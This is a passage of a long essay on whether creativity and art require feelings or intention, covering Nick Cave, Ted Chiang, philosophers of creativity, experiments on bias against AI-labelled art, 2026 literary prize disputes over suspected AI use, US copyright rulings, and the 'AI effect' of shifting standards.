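*Inside Jokes* suggests a better place to look: how a system corrects its own mistakes. Engineers now train language models on hard problems and give them a numerical reward for right answers. The models learn to stop partway through a solution, detect a false assumption, and go back. Dennett said this work gets done only if it's fun. He was talking about brains and evolution, but if the models feel nothing, the work itself doesn't require fun.

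Someone who shares Dennett's view of feelings could reply that the numerical reward is a primitive kind of mirth. The comparison is loose, because the model usually gets the reward for a right answer, whether or not it has caught a mistake. The reward also arrives only during training, when it changes the model's adjustable numbers. A finished chatbot can explain the tank in the joke about the two fish, but it gets no reward for working it out.

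## Claims since 2023 that art needs lived experience and intention

Researchers who tested machine jokes mostly asked whether people found them funny. Many artists and philosophers think a similar test would miss what matters about art, because they believe the worth of a song or story depends partly on where it came from. They often grant that machines may eventually produce convincing songs and stories, so many of their claims are attribution claims. But some of their claims also predict what machines will be able to produce.

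### Nick Cave on songs and suffering

Soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people began sending the Australian songwriter Nick Cave lyrics that it had written in his style. In *Issue #218* of his newsletter, The Red Hand Files, Cave (2023) told one of them, "This song sucks." He wrote that songs arise out of suffering, and that ChatGPT could not create a genuine one because it had "endured nothing".

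The word "genuine" makes this an attribution claim, so no song, however good, could disprove it. Cave allowed that ChatGPT might in time write a song that was "on the surface, indistinguishable from an original", but said it would still be a replication, "a kind of burlesque".

Other parts of the letter are easier to test. Cave wrote that a struggle with one's own limits comes before "the invention of a unique lyric of actual value", which suggests that a machine would never invent such a lyric. He also wrote that listeners recognize their own suffering in a good song. If they can do this only when the songwriter has suffered, a machine's song should not move them. Hofstadter's reaction to EMI's mazurka is evidence against this, at least for music without words.

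Three years later, Cave (2026) wrote in *Issue #359* that AI songs were, or soon would be, "too good". He expected them to be identical to human songs in presentation, "perhaps even superior", but without a soul. He now thought much better of AI songs, but his requirements for a song hadn't changed, since he had already said in 2023 that sounding right would not be enough.

In the same letter, Cave said people value music partly because they perceive the songwriter's struggle in it. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of what he says, because if a machine's song sounds the same as a person's, listeners can't hear whether anyone struggled. They would have to know, or assume, that a person wrote it.

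### Ted Chiang on choices and the intention to communicate

In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that art results from making many choices. By his estimate, a ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices and a hundred-word prompt only about a hundred, so the program has to fill in the rest. It can average the choices other writers have made, which is bland, or imitate one writer, which is derivative. Chiang thought neither would produce interesting art.

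That is a production claim, and it described the chatbots of 2024 fairly well. But the trained writers in Chakrabarty's experiment slightly preferred the fine-tuned model's prose to human prose. Chiang could call that prose derivative, though the human writers were imitating the same authors. Such systems also seem able to do more than average and mimic. One expert thought the code in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was completely new, though inventing a code is not the same as writing a novel.

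Chiang's count also depends on what he means by a choice. A language model selects each word of a ten-thousand-word story from many possible ones. He presumably wouldn't call these selections choices, because the model doesn't mean anything by them. So his argument about choices depends on his other argument, about intention.

Chiang said that language requires an intention to communicate, and that ChatGPT has none. It can print "I am happy to see you", he said, but it isn't happy to see anyone, whereas a dog can communicate that it is happy without words. He compared chatbots to butterflies whose wing spots look like a predator's eyes. The spots can fool a bird, but they don't make the butterfly dangerous.

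This is an attribution claim, because it concerns what the words count as, not which words appear. Chiang's best example was a Google commercial in which a father has the company's chatbot write his daughter's fan letter to an Olympic athlete. Google withdrew the commercial after many viewers objected. Chiang pointed out that nobody expects such a letter to be well written, and that the girl's own letter would probably have looked like countless others. Its value would have come from her meaning it. Similarly, an apology like "I'm sorry" is unoriginal but still worth having from someone sincere.

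The fan letter example is convincing, but it's a special case. The athlete wants to hear from this particular girl, so a letter from anyone else, even another equally sincere child, would not be a substitute. A reader who picks up a thriller at an airport usually has no such interest in its author.

Chiang has kept to his view, calling art "a concentrated form of intention" in a later talk published by TU Dresden. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), he told Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities that he found it hard to imagine AI helping writers do good work. He thought it had about as much potential for creative writing as scanography, a small genre of pictures made with digital scanners, has for visual art. Good books written with AI could prove this forecast wrong.

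### The intentional agency condition

Many philosophers hold that creativity in general requires intention. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) call this the intentional agency condition in *Creativity Reconsidered*. On this view, someone is creative only if they act on goals they consciously represent and desire. The word "consciously" connects the condition with felt experience, since a chess program also has a goal in some sense.

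The philosopher Berys Gaut gave the standard argument that creativity requires intention. If you knocked over some paints in a studio and they happened to form a beautiful and original painting on a canvas, nobody would call you creative, because you were just lucky. Gaut also denied that a tree is creative when it grows an elegant canopy of leaves, since a tree has no beliefs or desires.

In the example, Gaut assumes that a beautiful, original painting can come about without intention. The condition is therefore about what we can credit to the maker, and a machine can't refute it by painting well.

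But the example is persuasive largely because it contrasts intention with luck. Like Jefferson's contrast between feeling and chance, this one leaves out language models. Pearson and colleagues quote the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan's comparison with a guitar tuned to an open chord. When you strum it, the notes harmonize, which is no accident but need not be intended either. Training tunes a neural network in much the same way. Langland-Hassan adds that Neil Young's genes and experiences have tuned him too, so that songs can come from his subconscious without being flukes. The spilled paint shows that lucky accidents aren't creative, which leaves open whether a process has to be conscious to be more than an accident.

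Defenders of the condition can answer that the guitar isn't creative either, or appeal to Stokes's argument about praise. Langland-Hassan replies that we naturally praise artists, but that praise needn't be part of what "creative" means.

### Whether the person who writes the prompt supplies the intention

One reply to Chiang is that AI art usually does have a person's intention behind it, that of whoever wrote the prompt. *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* (2024) accepts that the programs themselves lack thought and intention, but argues that Chiang leaves no room for the many ways people might use them.

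This is not quite fair to Chiang, who said that someone who controlled every detail of an image by typing tens of thousands of words would deserve to be called an artist. He also discussed the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than a hundred thousand images with DALL-E 2, repeatedly revising his instructions, to get twenty for an exhibition. Chiang's objection was that companies sell these programs to people who want a lot of output for little effort.

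The two sides mostly disagree about how much the person contributes, which varies from case to case. Someone who types "a sad song about my father" may mean it deeply but didn't choose the image in the second verse that makes people cry. Pearson and colleagues add that prompters can't accurately predict the result, and that some image generators rewrite the prompt before using it.

Lack of foresight can't be decisive, though. Crosthwaite describes an avant-garde tradition of writing by mechanical procedure, in which the poet Jackson Mac Low sometimes let the procedure determine the whole outcome. If Mac Low still counts as their author, a person can be the author of poems without choosing the words. But his case is unusual because he wanted readers to think about the procedure as well, whereas a person who wants a sad song is usually interested only in the song.

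### Texts, lives and forgeries

Another reply is that readers respond to texts, not to their authors' lives. This idea dates back to at least the 1940s, when the critics William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that the author's intention was "neither available nor desirable as a standard" for judging a literary work. Roland Barthes went further in his 1967 essay "The Death of the Author". If they were right, a poem that rewards attention is no worse for having been written by a chatbot.

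Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels gave the strongest counterargument in 1982. If waves left marks in the sand that looked like lines of poetry, they said, the marks would only resemble words, and there would be nothing to interpret, because a text's meaning is simply what its author intended. Crosthwaite applied this to Kurzweil's Cybernetic Poet, saying that a student could trace patterns of imagery in one of its poems but would probably feel the exercise had been futile after learning where the poem came from.

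Waves that leave marks resembling words on a beach do so by luck. A language model puts words together as it does because of how millions of people have used them, and readers can rely on this. If a chatbot's recipe calls for two eggs, a cook who adds two eggs has read it correctly, even though no person is telling the cook anything. The absence of such a person matters enormously for an apology, though hardly at all for a recipe. People disagree about whether a poem is more like a recipe or an apology, and the answer may differ between poems.

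Forgeries are the best evidence that origin can matter even when nobody can see a difference. In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius declared that a newly discovered painting, *Supper at Emmaus*, was a masterpiece by Vermeer. In 1945 Han van Meegeren confessed that he had painted it. The painting hadn't changed, but it was no longer evidence of what Vermeer could do, and few people would now rank it with his best work. Those who agree with this judgment accept that a picture's worth depends on more than how it looks.

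The comparison gives Cave and Chiang less support than they need. Van Meegeren was conscious, worked with great care and knew exactly what he intended. His picture lost its standing because its claimed history was false, not because its maker lacked feelings. The picture also fooled an expert, so the comparison doesn't support a production claim.

The closest AI equivalent of a forgery is a song that people wrongly believe a human band made. In 2025 The Velvet Sundown had over a million monthly listeners on Spotify, where its profile described it as a "synthetic music project". Wu and Holmes (2026) warn that falsely presenting AI art as human may give audiences a greater sense of meaning while harming the artists whose work the AI learned from. But a song that everyone knows was made by AI deceives nobody, so a critic who thinks less of it needs a reason other than deception.

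### Whether people already call AI creative

The standard definition of creativity, as something new and valuable, doesn't mention an agent. The psychologist Teresa Amabile concludes that people judging a product's creativity shouldn't need to know where it came from. But Gaut's spilled painting is also new and valuable, which is a problem for this definition.

Pearson and colleagues accept that difficulty, but they reject the intentional agency condition as well. They argue that philosophers defended the condition mainly by appealing to how people ordinarily use the word "creative", and that people now use it of AI. They compared how often "creative AI", "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer" appeared in Google's collection of digitized books. Use of "creative AI" rose sharply from about 2017, and they also found a recent rise in a large collection of online news.

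These counts are weak evidence. Pearson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the writers may have been denying that AI is creative. "Creative AI" can also mean AI for creative work, much as "creative software" does. And the phrase would have become more common because writers were discussing AI so much more, even if they were no readier to call it creative. The published trends also stop in 2022, when hardly anyone had used ChatGPT.

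Some philosophers call AI creative while explicitly denying that it has conscious intentions. This is better evidence because they aren't mistakenly attributing intentions to it. Ordinary usage is less clear. Pearson and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Caterina Moruzzi in which people rated artificial agents well below humans for both agency and creativity, and tended to give similar answers to the two questions. This is roughly what we would expect if many people still accept something like the condition.

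Pearson and colleagues propose instead to treat creativity as an ability. To call someone or something creative is to infer that it is organized in a way that lets it produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. The clumsy visitor to the studio isn't creative in this sense because she couldn't repeat her result. Emily Brontë does qualify, although she published only one novel, because *Wuthering Heights* took many smaller creative steps and careful planning, so she could almost certainly have written another.

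On this account, an intention is good evidence of the ability but not a requirement for it. If a painter says what she is going to paint and then paints it, we can be fairly sure it wasn't luck. Other evidence can show this too, such as a long record of good work or a story that improves when someone criticizes a draft. Language models can supply both. Pearson and colleagues keep a weaker link between creativity and praise. They say that people who call AI creative approve of what it can do without thinking it deserves any credit.

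This deals with the spilled paint better than the intentional agency condition does, because it explains what was wrong with luck without bringing in consciousness. But someone who cares about credit can agree that a model has the ability and still reserve the word "creative" for those who deserve credit for using it. Counting how often people use the word can't settle that disagreement, although Pearson and colleagues are right that people who hold this view were the first to appeal to ordinary usage.

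### What changes when only the label changes

Researchers can test how much people care who made a work by changing only its stated author, as Porter and Machery did with poems. The results show what people value, but not whether making such a work requires feelings or intentions.

In sixteen such experiments, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans had 27,491 people read creative writing, most of it by ChatGPT. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that readers consistently gave lower ratings when they thought a machine had written the text. The ratings were 6.2% lower on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, or about 0.3 points lower for a text that would otherwise score 5 out of 7.

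The effect was small, but it didn't reliably shrink when participants first read about AI's impressive abilities, or when the researchers gave the program a name and a gender. Readers marked a text down just as much when they were told that a person had written it with AI as a tool, which suggests that many of them would not accept that the prompter supplies what the AI lacks. The label's effect on behavior was less clear than its effect on ratings. In one experiment, described in the study's *Online Appendix*, people could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another sample, and the label had no significant effect on whether they did.

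Perceived authenticity best explained the lower ratings. In several experiments, the effect of the label also disappeared once the researchers controlled for how well participants thought the author understood human feelings and experiences. This fits Cave's view of what people want from art. But participants answered all these questions about the same text in one sitting, so those who disliked a story for some other reason may have rated its author lower on every question.

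Raj, Berg and Seamans had initially reported, in *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), that the label made no meaningful difference to how people rated short stories. A few experiments can easily miss an effect of this size.

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) combined the results of many earlier experiments with pictures. Labeling a picture as AI-made moderately lowered judgments of its meaning, such as how profound or creative it was. The label had small negative effects on emotional responses such as liking, and on how people saw basic features such as color. *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effects were weaker among younger people, and that de Rooij thinks they may fade, as resistance to photography did. Many of the experiments presented AI as an independent artist, which is not how most artists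 use it and may have made people more hostile.

The result about color shows that part of the effect is bias, since it is a mistake to see a picture's colors as duller because a machine made it. The other results may partly reflect a considered view about what makes art valuable. Someone who calls a picture less authentic because a machine made it may be right, depending on what she means by authentic.

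Helping viewers find meaning in a picture seems to reduce the bias against pictures with an AI label. *Where does the bias begin*, an experiment with figurative and abstract art, reports average liking scores of 4.77 for pictures with an AI label and 5.17 for those with a human label. The gap shrank to roughly 0.12 when viewers also got cues about how to interpret the pictures.

People's beliefs about creativity also affect how they judge art. *Defending humankind* describes four experiments in which people liked the same work less if they thought AI had made it. In one experiment, the whole difference came from participants who already believed that creativity is uniquely human, according to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable if they are*.

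Results for music are mixed. Wu and Holmes found that people who thought AI had composed a piece imagined fewer and less engaging stories as they listened, even when a person had composed it. This seems to happen because listeners think an AI composer has less to communicate, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*. That is close to Chiang's point about intention, but the effect depended on what listeners believed about the composer's intention, whether or not they were right. Suqi Chia and colleagues, however, found no bias when they randomly labeled the same AI-generated pop songs as human or AI work (PsyPost, *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias in new pop music*), and *AI composer bias* (2022) found none for electronic music. Perhaps listeners expect less of a personal message from these kinds of music, or already expect machines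 to be involved.

### Favorite pictures without labels

Outside experiments, people often have to guess who made a work. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analyzed an online test in which 11,123 blog readers looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and guessed which ones a person had made. The typical reader got 60% right. The two pictures readers most often named as their favorite were both AI-generated.

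People said their own favorite picture was human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else said so of the same pictures only 54.6% of the time. The gap was about as large for AI pictures as for human ones. People may treat being moved by a picture as a sign that somebody with feelings made it. If so, many of them hold a sign claim without ever having argued for it. But people named their favorite after guessing who had made each picture, so they may have liked it because they already believed a human made it, as with the Czech stanzas.

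Either way, these viewers did not reliably detect a human life behind the work, the way Cave thinks listeners do with songs. The group most hostile to AI art chose AI pictures 47% of the time, compared with 60% for the most enthusiastic group. But in every group, at least a third named an AI picture as their favorite and believed a person had made it.

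## Literary prizes and copyright: judging the author's history instead of the text

Mistaking AI work for a person's matters more in a literary prize than in an online picture quiz, because the prize gives money and a reputation to a named author. In 2026, several prize organizers faced accusations that a winner had used AI. They couldn't settle the matter by rereading the story, so they asked to see the author's drafts.

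### Two accusations and two reviews

In May 2026 the British magazine *Granta* published the five regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. One was "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. Readers on social media soon said that it sounded like AI, and many posted results from AI detectors, which estimate from a text's wording whether a machine wrote it. According to *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026), someone also ran every winning story since 2012 through the detector Pangram, which flagged Nazir's story and two others. Scroll.in identifies those two as the 2026 winners from Malta and India.

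The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, at first said it would trust its writers, since everyone on the shortlist had stated that they used no AI. In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026), its director-general, Razmi Farook, gave two reasons for not using detectors: they make mistakes, and the prize is for unpublished fiction, so running entries through outside software raises problems of consent and ownership. Consent and ownership are a good reason not to screen thousands of entries, but a weaker reason not to check the winning stories, which *Granta* had already published.

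The foundation then spent a month talking to the regional winners about how they worked and examining their drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. On 22 June Farook's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) announced that the foundation was satisfied that none of them had used AI to write their stories. Eight days later Nazir won the overall prize, which had drawn 7,806 entries. *Granta* stopped publishing the winners, and the foundation has postponed the next prize until January 2027 while it reviews its rules.

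Critics quoted the sentence "She had the kind of walking that made benches become men" from Nazir's story. Dancey-Downs, in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, calls such lines confusing. The chair of the judges, Louise Doughty, called the story original and poetic, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). Readers will take the sentence for a glitch if they suspect a machine wrote it, or for a bold image if they trust the author. Dated drafts can help show who is right, since the sentence alone can't.

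The second case began in October, when the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter". In the story, a father quits his civil service job and spends the family's money on exotic fish during hyperinflation. Days later, *The Atlantic* published Vauhini Vara's article "Yet Another Literary Prizewinner Seems to Be AI". Pangram had flagged almost the whole story, apart from an excerpt from another author's poem.

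Kundizeza denied using AI and said he had drawn on his own family's life. He also objected to the suggestion that the story was suspiciously unlike his earlier work, arguing that writers can change their style and improve over five years (Mutsaka, 2026, *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*).

The prize's trustees opened a review on 11 October and announced the result a month later on the Caine Prize's *Press* page. They had interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent forensic investigator had analyzed the metadata of his drafts, which records when someone created and changed a file. The drafts were four Word documents, representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing. Kundizeza and the magazine also documented how the story developed between April and June 2025, when he communicated at length with the poet who had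 inspired it. The review found no evidence of AI, and the award stood.

The reviews cleared both men, so neither story is evidence about what machines can write.

### The charge of bias

Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, told NPR in *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) that anyone who denied bias in such accusations was lying, and that "it is racism". Critics make this charge about both the detectors and their users.

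Kejera says that detectors are biased against people who speak "non-standard" English, and cites a 2023 Stanford study which found that many detectors mistook the writing of non-native speakers for AI. But NPR points out that the study predates Pangram, and that most studies of Pangram have found no such errors. *The Atlantic* told NPR that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners of the Caine Prize as fully human. Those winners were African writers too, so this is some evidence against a general bias. It doesn't show that Pangram is right about any particular story, and the Caine Prize's review found nothing to support Pangram's rating of Kundizeza's.

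Even a very accurate detector would wrongly flag some honest writers if prizes used it on every entry. If it misclassified one human story in a thousand, it would flag about eight of 7,800 human stories. The Authors Guild, which represents writers in the United States, warns against accusing anyone based on a detector alone.

Accuracy studies are less able to answer the charge against the accusers, because people choose which stories to test. If they mostly test African and Caribbean writers, those writers will be the ones who have to defend themselves, however good the software is. Many of the writers accused in 2026 were Black, though the accused also included John Edward DeMicoli, the Maltese winner of the Commonwealth Prize's Canada and Europe region.

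People also choose what to count as evidence. Kejera describes critics who said Nazir's story won because prize juries like formulaic postcolonial fiction, which a chatbot could easily produce. In Kundizeza's case, the supposed evidence included stereotypes about African life. Kejera, who was on the Commonwealth shortlist in 2020, reread every winning story since 2012 and found shared trends, such as characters who long for distant relatives, but no formula.

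Judging authors by their records has drawbacks too. DeMicoli, whom the foundation also cleared, argued that documentary evidence should count for far more than a detector's score, according to WhosWho.mt's *Documentary evidence carries far greater weight* (2026). That standard works for writers who keep files, but an equally innocent writer who works by hand and throws away each draft would have much less to show. Even a good record doesn't convince everyone. Kundizeza told NPR that some people still believe Pangram.

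### Prizes that allow AI

Even when organizers know how an author worked, they still have to decide how much AI use to allow. In September the jury of the Prix Goncourt, France's top literary prize, dropped a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien from its longlist after accusations that he had used AI. He said he had used it for research but not to write the book. In October his Canadian publisher said it had confirmed that he used AI in the writing process, and cut ties with him. The Goncourt went to Philippe Jaenada, who has acknowledged using AI in his own novel. Blick's *Philippe Jaenada défend son utilisation de l'IA et s'en amuse* (2026) reports that he calls his use limited and playful.

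A fantasy novel won both the grand prize and the readers' vote in a contest run by the Japanese publisher AlphaPolis. It then emerged that AI had produced most of the novel. The text was still the one readers had voted for, but AlphaPolis changed its rules to ban AI-generated works and canceled the printed book and the manga version, as Automaton's *AI-generated isekai novel that won a literary contest Grand Prize* reports.

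The Hoshi Award, which the Japanese newspaper company Nikkei runs in memory of the science-fiction writer Shinichi Hoshi, takes the opposite approach. Its rules accept entries from "non-humans (artificial intelligence and so on)", as long as the entrant names a guardian or agent the organizers can contact. The judges receive no personal information about any entrant.

Nikkei's *日経「星新一賞」グランプリに しゃみずい 氏* (2026) reports that the organizers of the Hoshi Shinichi Award counted 491 of that year's 2,107 entries (23%) as partly AI-made, up from 93 of 1,657 (about 6%) the year before. Three of the four winners in the general division, including the Grand Prix winner, had used AI.

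These figures show how many writers used AI but not how much it wrote. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* collects what the winners disclosed. The Grand Prix winner, who wrote "Genome Tower", apparently used AI only to invent the name of a fictional disease. Another winner said that working with AI felt more like "choosing" than "writing". A third started with material from ChatGPT, corrected its muddled pronouns and broken logic, and changed the ending. The organizers put all three in the same category, so we can't conclude from the figures that machines wrote most of the winning stories.

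Three French technology entrepreneurs went further in October and announced the Prix Pascal, for unpublished fiction in French that a person has written with AI. They plan to award it in mid-December. The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books 'written with AI'* (2026) quotes their statement that "only the work itself matters". But Dancey-Downs notes that entrants must also submit their prompts and describe their process, to prove that a machine did the writing. The organizers therefore rely on provenance as much as the Caine Prize's trustees do, since a novelist who wrote her entry without AI would break their rules.

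### The human author in American copyright law

Copyright officials faced this question before the prize juries did. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system he called the Creativity Machine and applied to register a picture it had made, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, he described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine", named the machine as its only author and claimed only to own the copyright. The US Copyright Office refused because no human had created the picture.

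Thaler sued. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. It gave no reasons (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Its decision leaves the appeals court's ruling in place but doesn't mean the justices agreed with it. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) describes the ruling as "unaddressed" by the Supreme Court.

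The case was an unusually clear test because Thaler claimed no part in making the picture. Most people who use AI want credit for their own contribution, and a ruling about a work with no human author doesn't settle how much they must contribute to get copyright.

The Copyright Office refused Thaler's application because no human made the picture. Nelson, in *SCOTUS Rejects Thaler's Appeal*, explains the outcome by saying that authorship "requires a human mind", which makes the rule sound like an attribution claim about consciousness. But the Office doesn't ask human applicants about their minds, and a work's protection doesn't depend on what its author felt while making it.

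Animals provide a better test of whether consciousness makes something an author, because a monkey almost certainly has feelings. The Copyright Office's manual gives a photograph taken by a monkey as an example of something it will not register. In 2018 another federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit on behalf of a macaque that had taken pictures of itself with a photographer's camera, because the Copyright Act doesn't allow animals to sue. So having feelings doesn't make a creature an author under American law. Even if someone proved that the Creativity Machine was conscious, Thaler would still have to persuade a court to drop the requirement that an author be human.

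One common justification for the rule is that copyright gives people an incentive to create, and a program will produce pictures without one. Thaler could answer that the people who build and run such programs do respond to incentives, and that protecting the output would encourage them. Neither side needs a theory of consciousness to argue this, because the disagreement is about economics.

### Why a ghostwriter would be disqualified too

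Organizers who require entrants to submit their own work would disqualify a novelist who entered a ghostwriter's story, however much the ghostwriter felt while writing it. As with van Meegeren's fake Vermeer, the objection is to the false claim about who made the work, and it applies equally to a novelist who enters a chatbot's story without disclosing it.

Another reason is fairness, since a person who spends 27 hours on a story shouldn't have to compete with someone who generates fifty in an afternoon and enters the best one. The Commonwealth Prize is also meant to help new writers, and Farook says many of its finalists are early in their careers. Prize money and attention can encourage such a writer, but not a chatbot, to produce a second book.

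Some of the people involved did talk about the life behind the work, as artists like Nick Cave do. Farook described the entrants as people with "deeply personal stories", and Kundizeza used nearly the same phrase about "The Blue Fighter". They may well believe that fiction needs lived experience. The organizers of the Hoshi Award could believe this too and still accept entries from machines, because judges can reward a good story without implying anything about what its author felt.

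Provenance also has a practical advantage over feeling because people can check it. An investigator can work out when someone edited four Word documents, but nobody has a comparable way to establish what Kundizeza felt while typing them. The Caine Prize's published findings don't mention his feelings.

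## Changed standards after machines succeed: fair revision or evasion

The publisher AlphaPolis banned AI-generated novels only after one had won its contest. Similarly, people who say that an ability requires a mind often raise the requirement once a machine has met it. AI researchers call this the AI effect and have complained about it for more than fifty years.

### Three versions of the complaint

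By about 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler had come up with a line that people usually quote as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". His online *CV* gives the wording as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The misquotation turns the line into a joke about the name of a research field. Tesler was talking about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who therefore have to say that whatever a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence.

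Daring Fireball (2016) quotes Pamela McCorduck, who wrote the AI history *Machines Who Think* (1979), as saying that every time somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, there was a "chorus of critics to say, 'That's not thinking'". Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought people reacted this way because the ability had been explained. Prospect quotes him as saying that "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical".

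Turing (1950) had already compared this process to peeling an onion. We explain one mental operation mechanically, decide that it wasn't part of the real mind, and strip it off like a skin. Then we do the same with what is left. He wondered whether we would ever reach the real mind or only "the skin which has nothing in it", and he admitted that the argument was not convincing.

If Brooks is right, people should think less of a program after learning how it works. *Alexa, Can I Program You?* (2021) describes a test of this on students who learned to program Amazon's voice assistant. The researchers predicted that the students would find Alexa less intelligent afterwards, but the students found it more intelligent, perhaps because it was more complex than they had thought. This is only modest evidence against Brooks, since someone can program Alexa without knowing much about how it recognizes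 speech.

According to Prospect, once handwriting recognition became a useful product, people decided it had never been AI. But critics were not always the ones who removed the label. From the late 1980s, researchers themselves gradually dropped the term "AI" in favor of narrower names such as "neural networks".

McCorduck also had a generous standard of her own. She wrote that if thinking means making the kind of difficult judgments people usually leave to experts, then AI programs were already doing it. A critic who denied that the programs were thinking would have changed standards only if they had previously accepted that definition.

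### Experiments on people who read about AI

When AlphaGo was beating the best Go players, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people kept turning the conversation to what AI still couldn't do. In a study described in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), they listed 20 human attributes and asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. People rated humans higher on all 20, even on doing computations. The gap was small for ten "shared" attributes, such as using logic and remembering things, and large for ten "distinctive" ones, such as holding beliefs, feeling love and having a sense of humor.

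About 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. In a later experiment, just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. Another experiment checked whether participants were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The five studies had 5,111 participants in all.

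Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would downgrade the shared attributes, but people who had read about AI still considered logic as essential to being human as before. Participants gave more weight to what machines lacked without giving less to what machines could do, whereas McCorduck's critics discounted what machines had achieved. Participants also rated what is essential to being human, which is a different question from what counts as thinking or what requires felt experience. And they had made no earlier claims about machines that they might have needed to defend.

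Santoro and Monin point out that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous. Later experiments on related questions have found changes in both directions. *Moving the Goal Posts* reports that after ChatGPT came out, people in Reddit art forums and reviewers on Artnet put more weight on criteria that don't apply to AI. Much else changed in those years, so an experiment in the same paper is better evidence. In it, people judging a human-made sculpture gave such criteria more weight if they had first judged an AI-made one than if they had seen only human-made sculptures.

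According to pilyoung's summary of *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024), 133 people answered questions about the mind before and after reading examples of ChatGPT handling difficult questions. Afterwards they gave higher ratings to their own abilities to act and to feel, but thought these abilities were less unique to humans.

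The similarity between machines and humans may matter here. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports experiments in which people saw human employees as less human when machines had social and emotional skills. The effect was weaker when the machines also had abilities that no human has, and people then contrasted the machines with humans.

### Why a good test can stop working

Some changes of standard are correct. To beat the world chess champion, a person needs years of study, a good memory and the ability to plan, and someone who has all this can usually do many other things too. Deep Blue won mainly by very fast search and could do almost nothing else. In 2001, American Heritage reported that most people had come to believe the win showed only that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculations. These people had learned something relevant, even though their change of view looks like the AI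 effect.

Suppose a critic in 1970 thought that a machine with general intelligence would have an even chance of beating the chess champion, and a machine without it one chance in a thousand. A win would then favor general intelligence by 500 to 1. In 1997 she learns that fast search is enough to win, so she now has to give a machine without general intelligence about an even chance too. The ratio falls to about 1, and the win is almost no evidence of general intelligence. She can still take a human champion's wins as a sign of intelligence, because no human can search that fast.

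The standard for arithmetic also changed, much earlier. A clerk has to concentrate to add up a long column correctly, but a pocket calculator doesn't. By 1950 Turing was answering critics who thought a machine could be identified because its arithmetic would be too accurate. Hardly anyone calls it evasive to say that a calculator isn't thinking.

But the critic's estimate of one in a thousand was wrong. Her new standard is better than her old one, but she should still admit that she misjudged what chess requires.

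The defense also needs a fact about the machine that she didn't know when she proposed the test. "It's only computation" doesn't qualify, because she knew in 1970 that any computer that won at chess would do it by computation. If that disqualified the machine, she should never have offered chess as a test.

Language models make the defense harder to use. Deep Blue's engineers could explain how it chose its moves. Engineers can explain that a language model was trained to predict text, but they can say much less about how it finds a new proof.

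### Four questions for a critic who changes her standard

Four questions help to separate a fair revision from an evasion:

- Did the critic state the inner condition before the machine succeeded?
- Has she admitted that her earlier forecast was wrong?
- Does her new claim rule anything out?
- Does she have a reason for the change apart from the machine's success?

In an invented example, the poetry critic Helen Marsh writes in 2015 that no machine will ever write a sonnet that moves her, because only someone who has grieved can write about grief. In 2025 a friend shows her an unsigned sonnet about a dead father. She cries, and then learns that a chatbot wrote it. A week later she publishes an essay arguing that a poem is a message from one mortal person to another, so the chatbot's sonnet isn't a poem.

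Marsh mentioned grief in 2015 only to explain why machines would fail. She didn't say that a moving sonnet wouldn't count if its author had never grieved. Jefferson did set such a condition for a sonnet in 1949, so he had nothing to revise. Marsh's condition is new, or at least she had never stated it.

People can hold a condition they have never put into words. *Summits and Goalposts*, by an academic who posts as gus1365199, describes a student who had close friends online, all of them human. Discussing AI companions made the student notice an assumption behind these friendships, that if one friend traveled near the other, they would meet. Even before that discussion, the student would have been hurt to learn that a friend had been a short drive away and hadn't said anything, so the student hadn't invented the condition to exclude chatbots.

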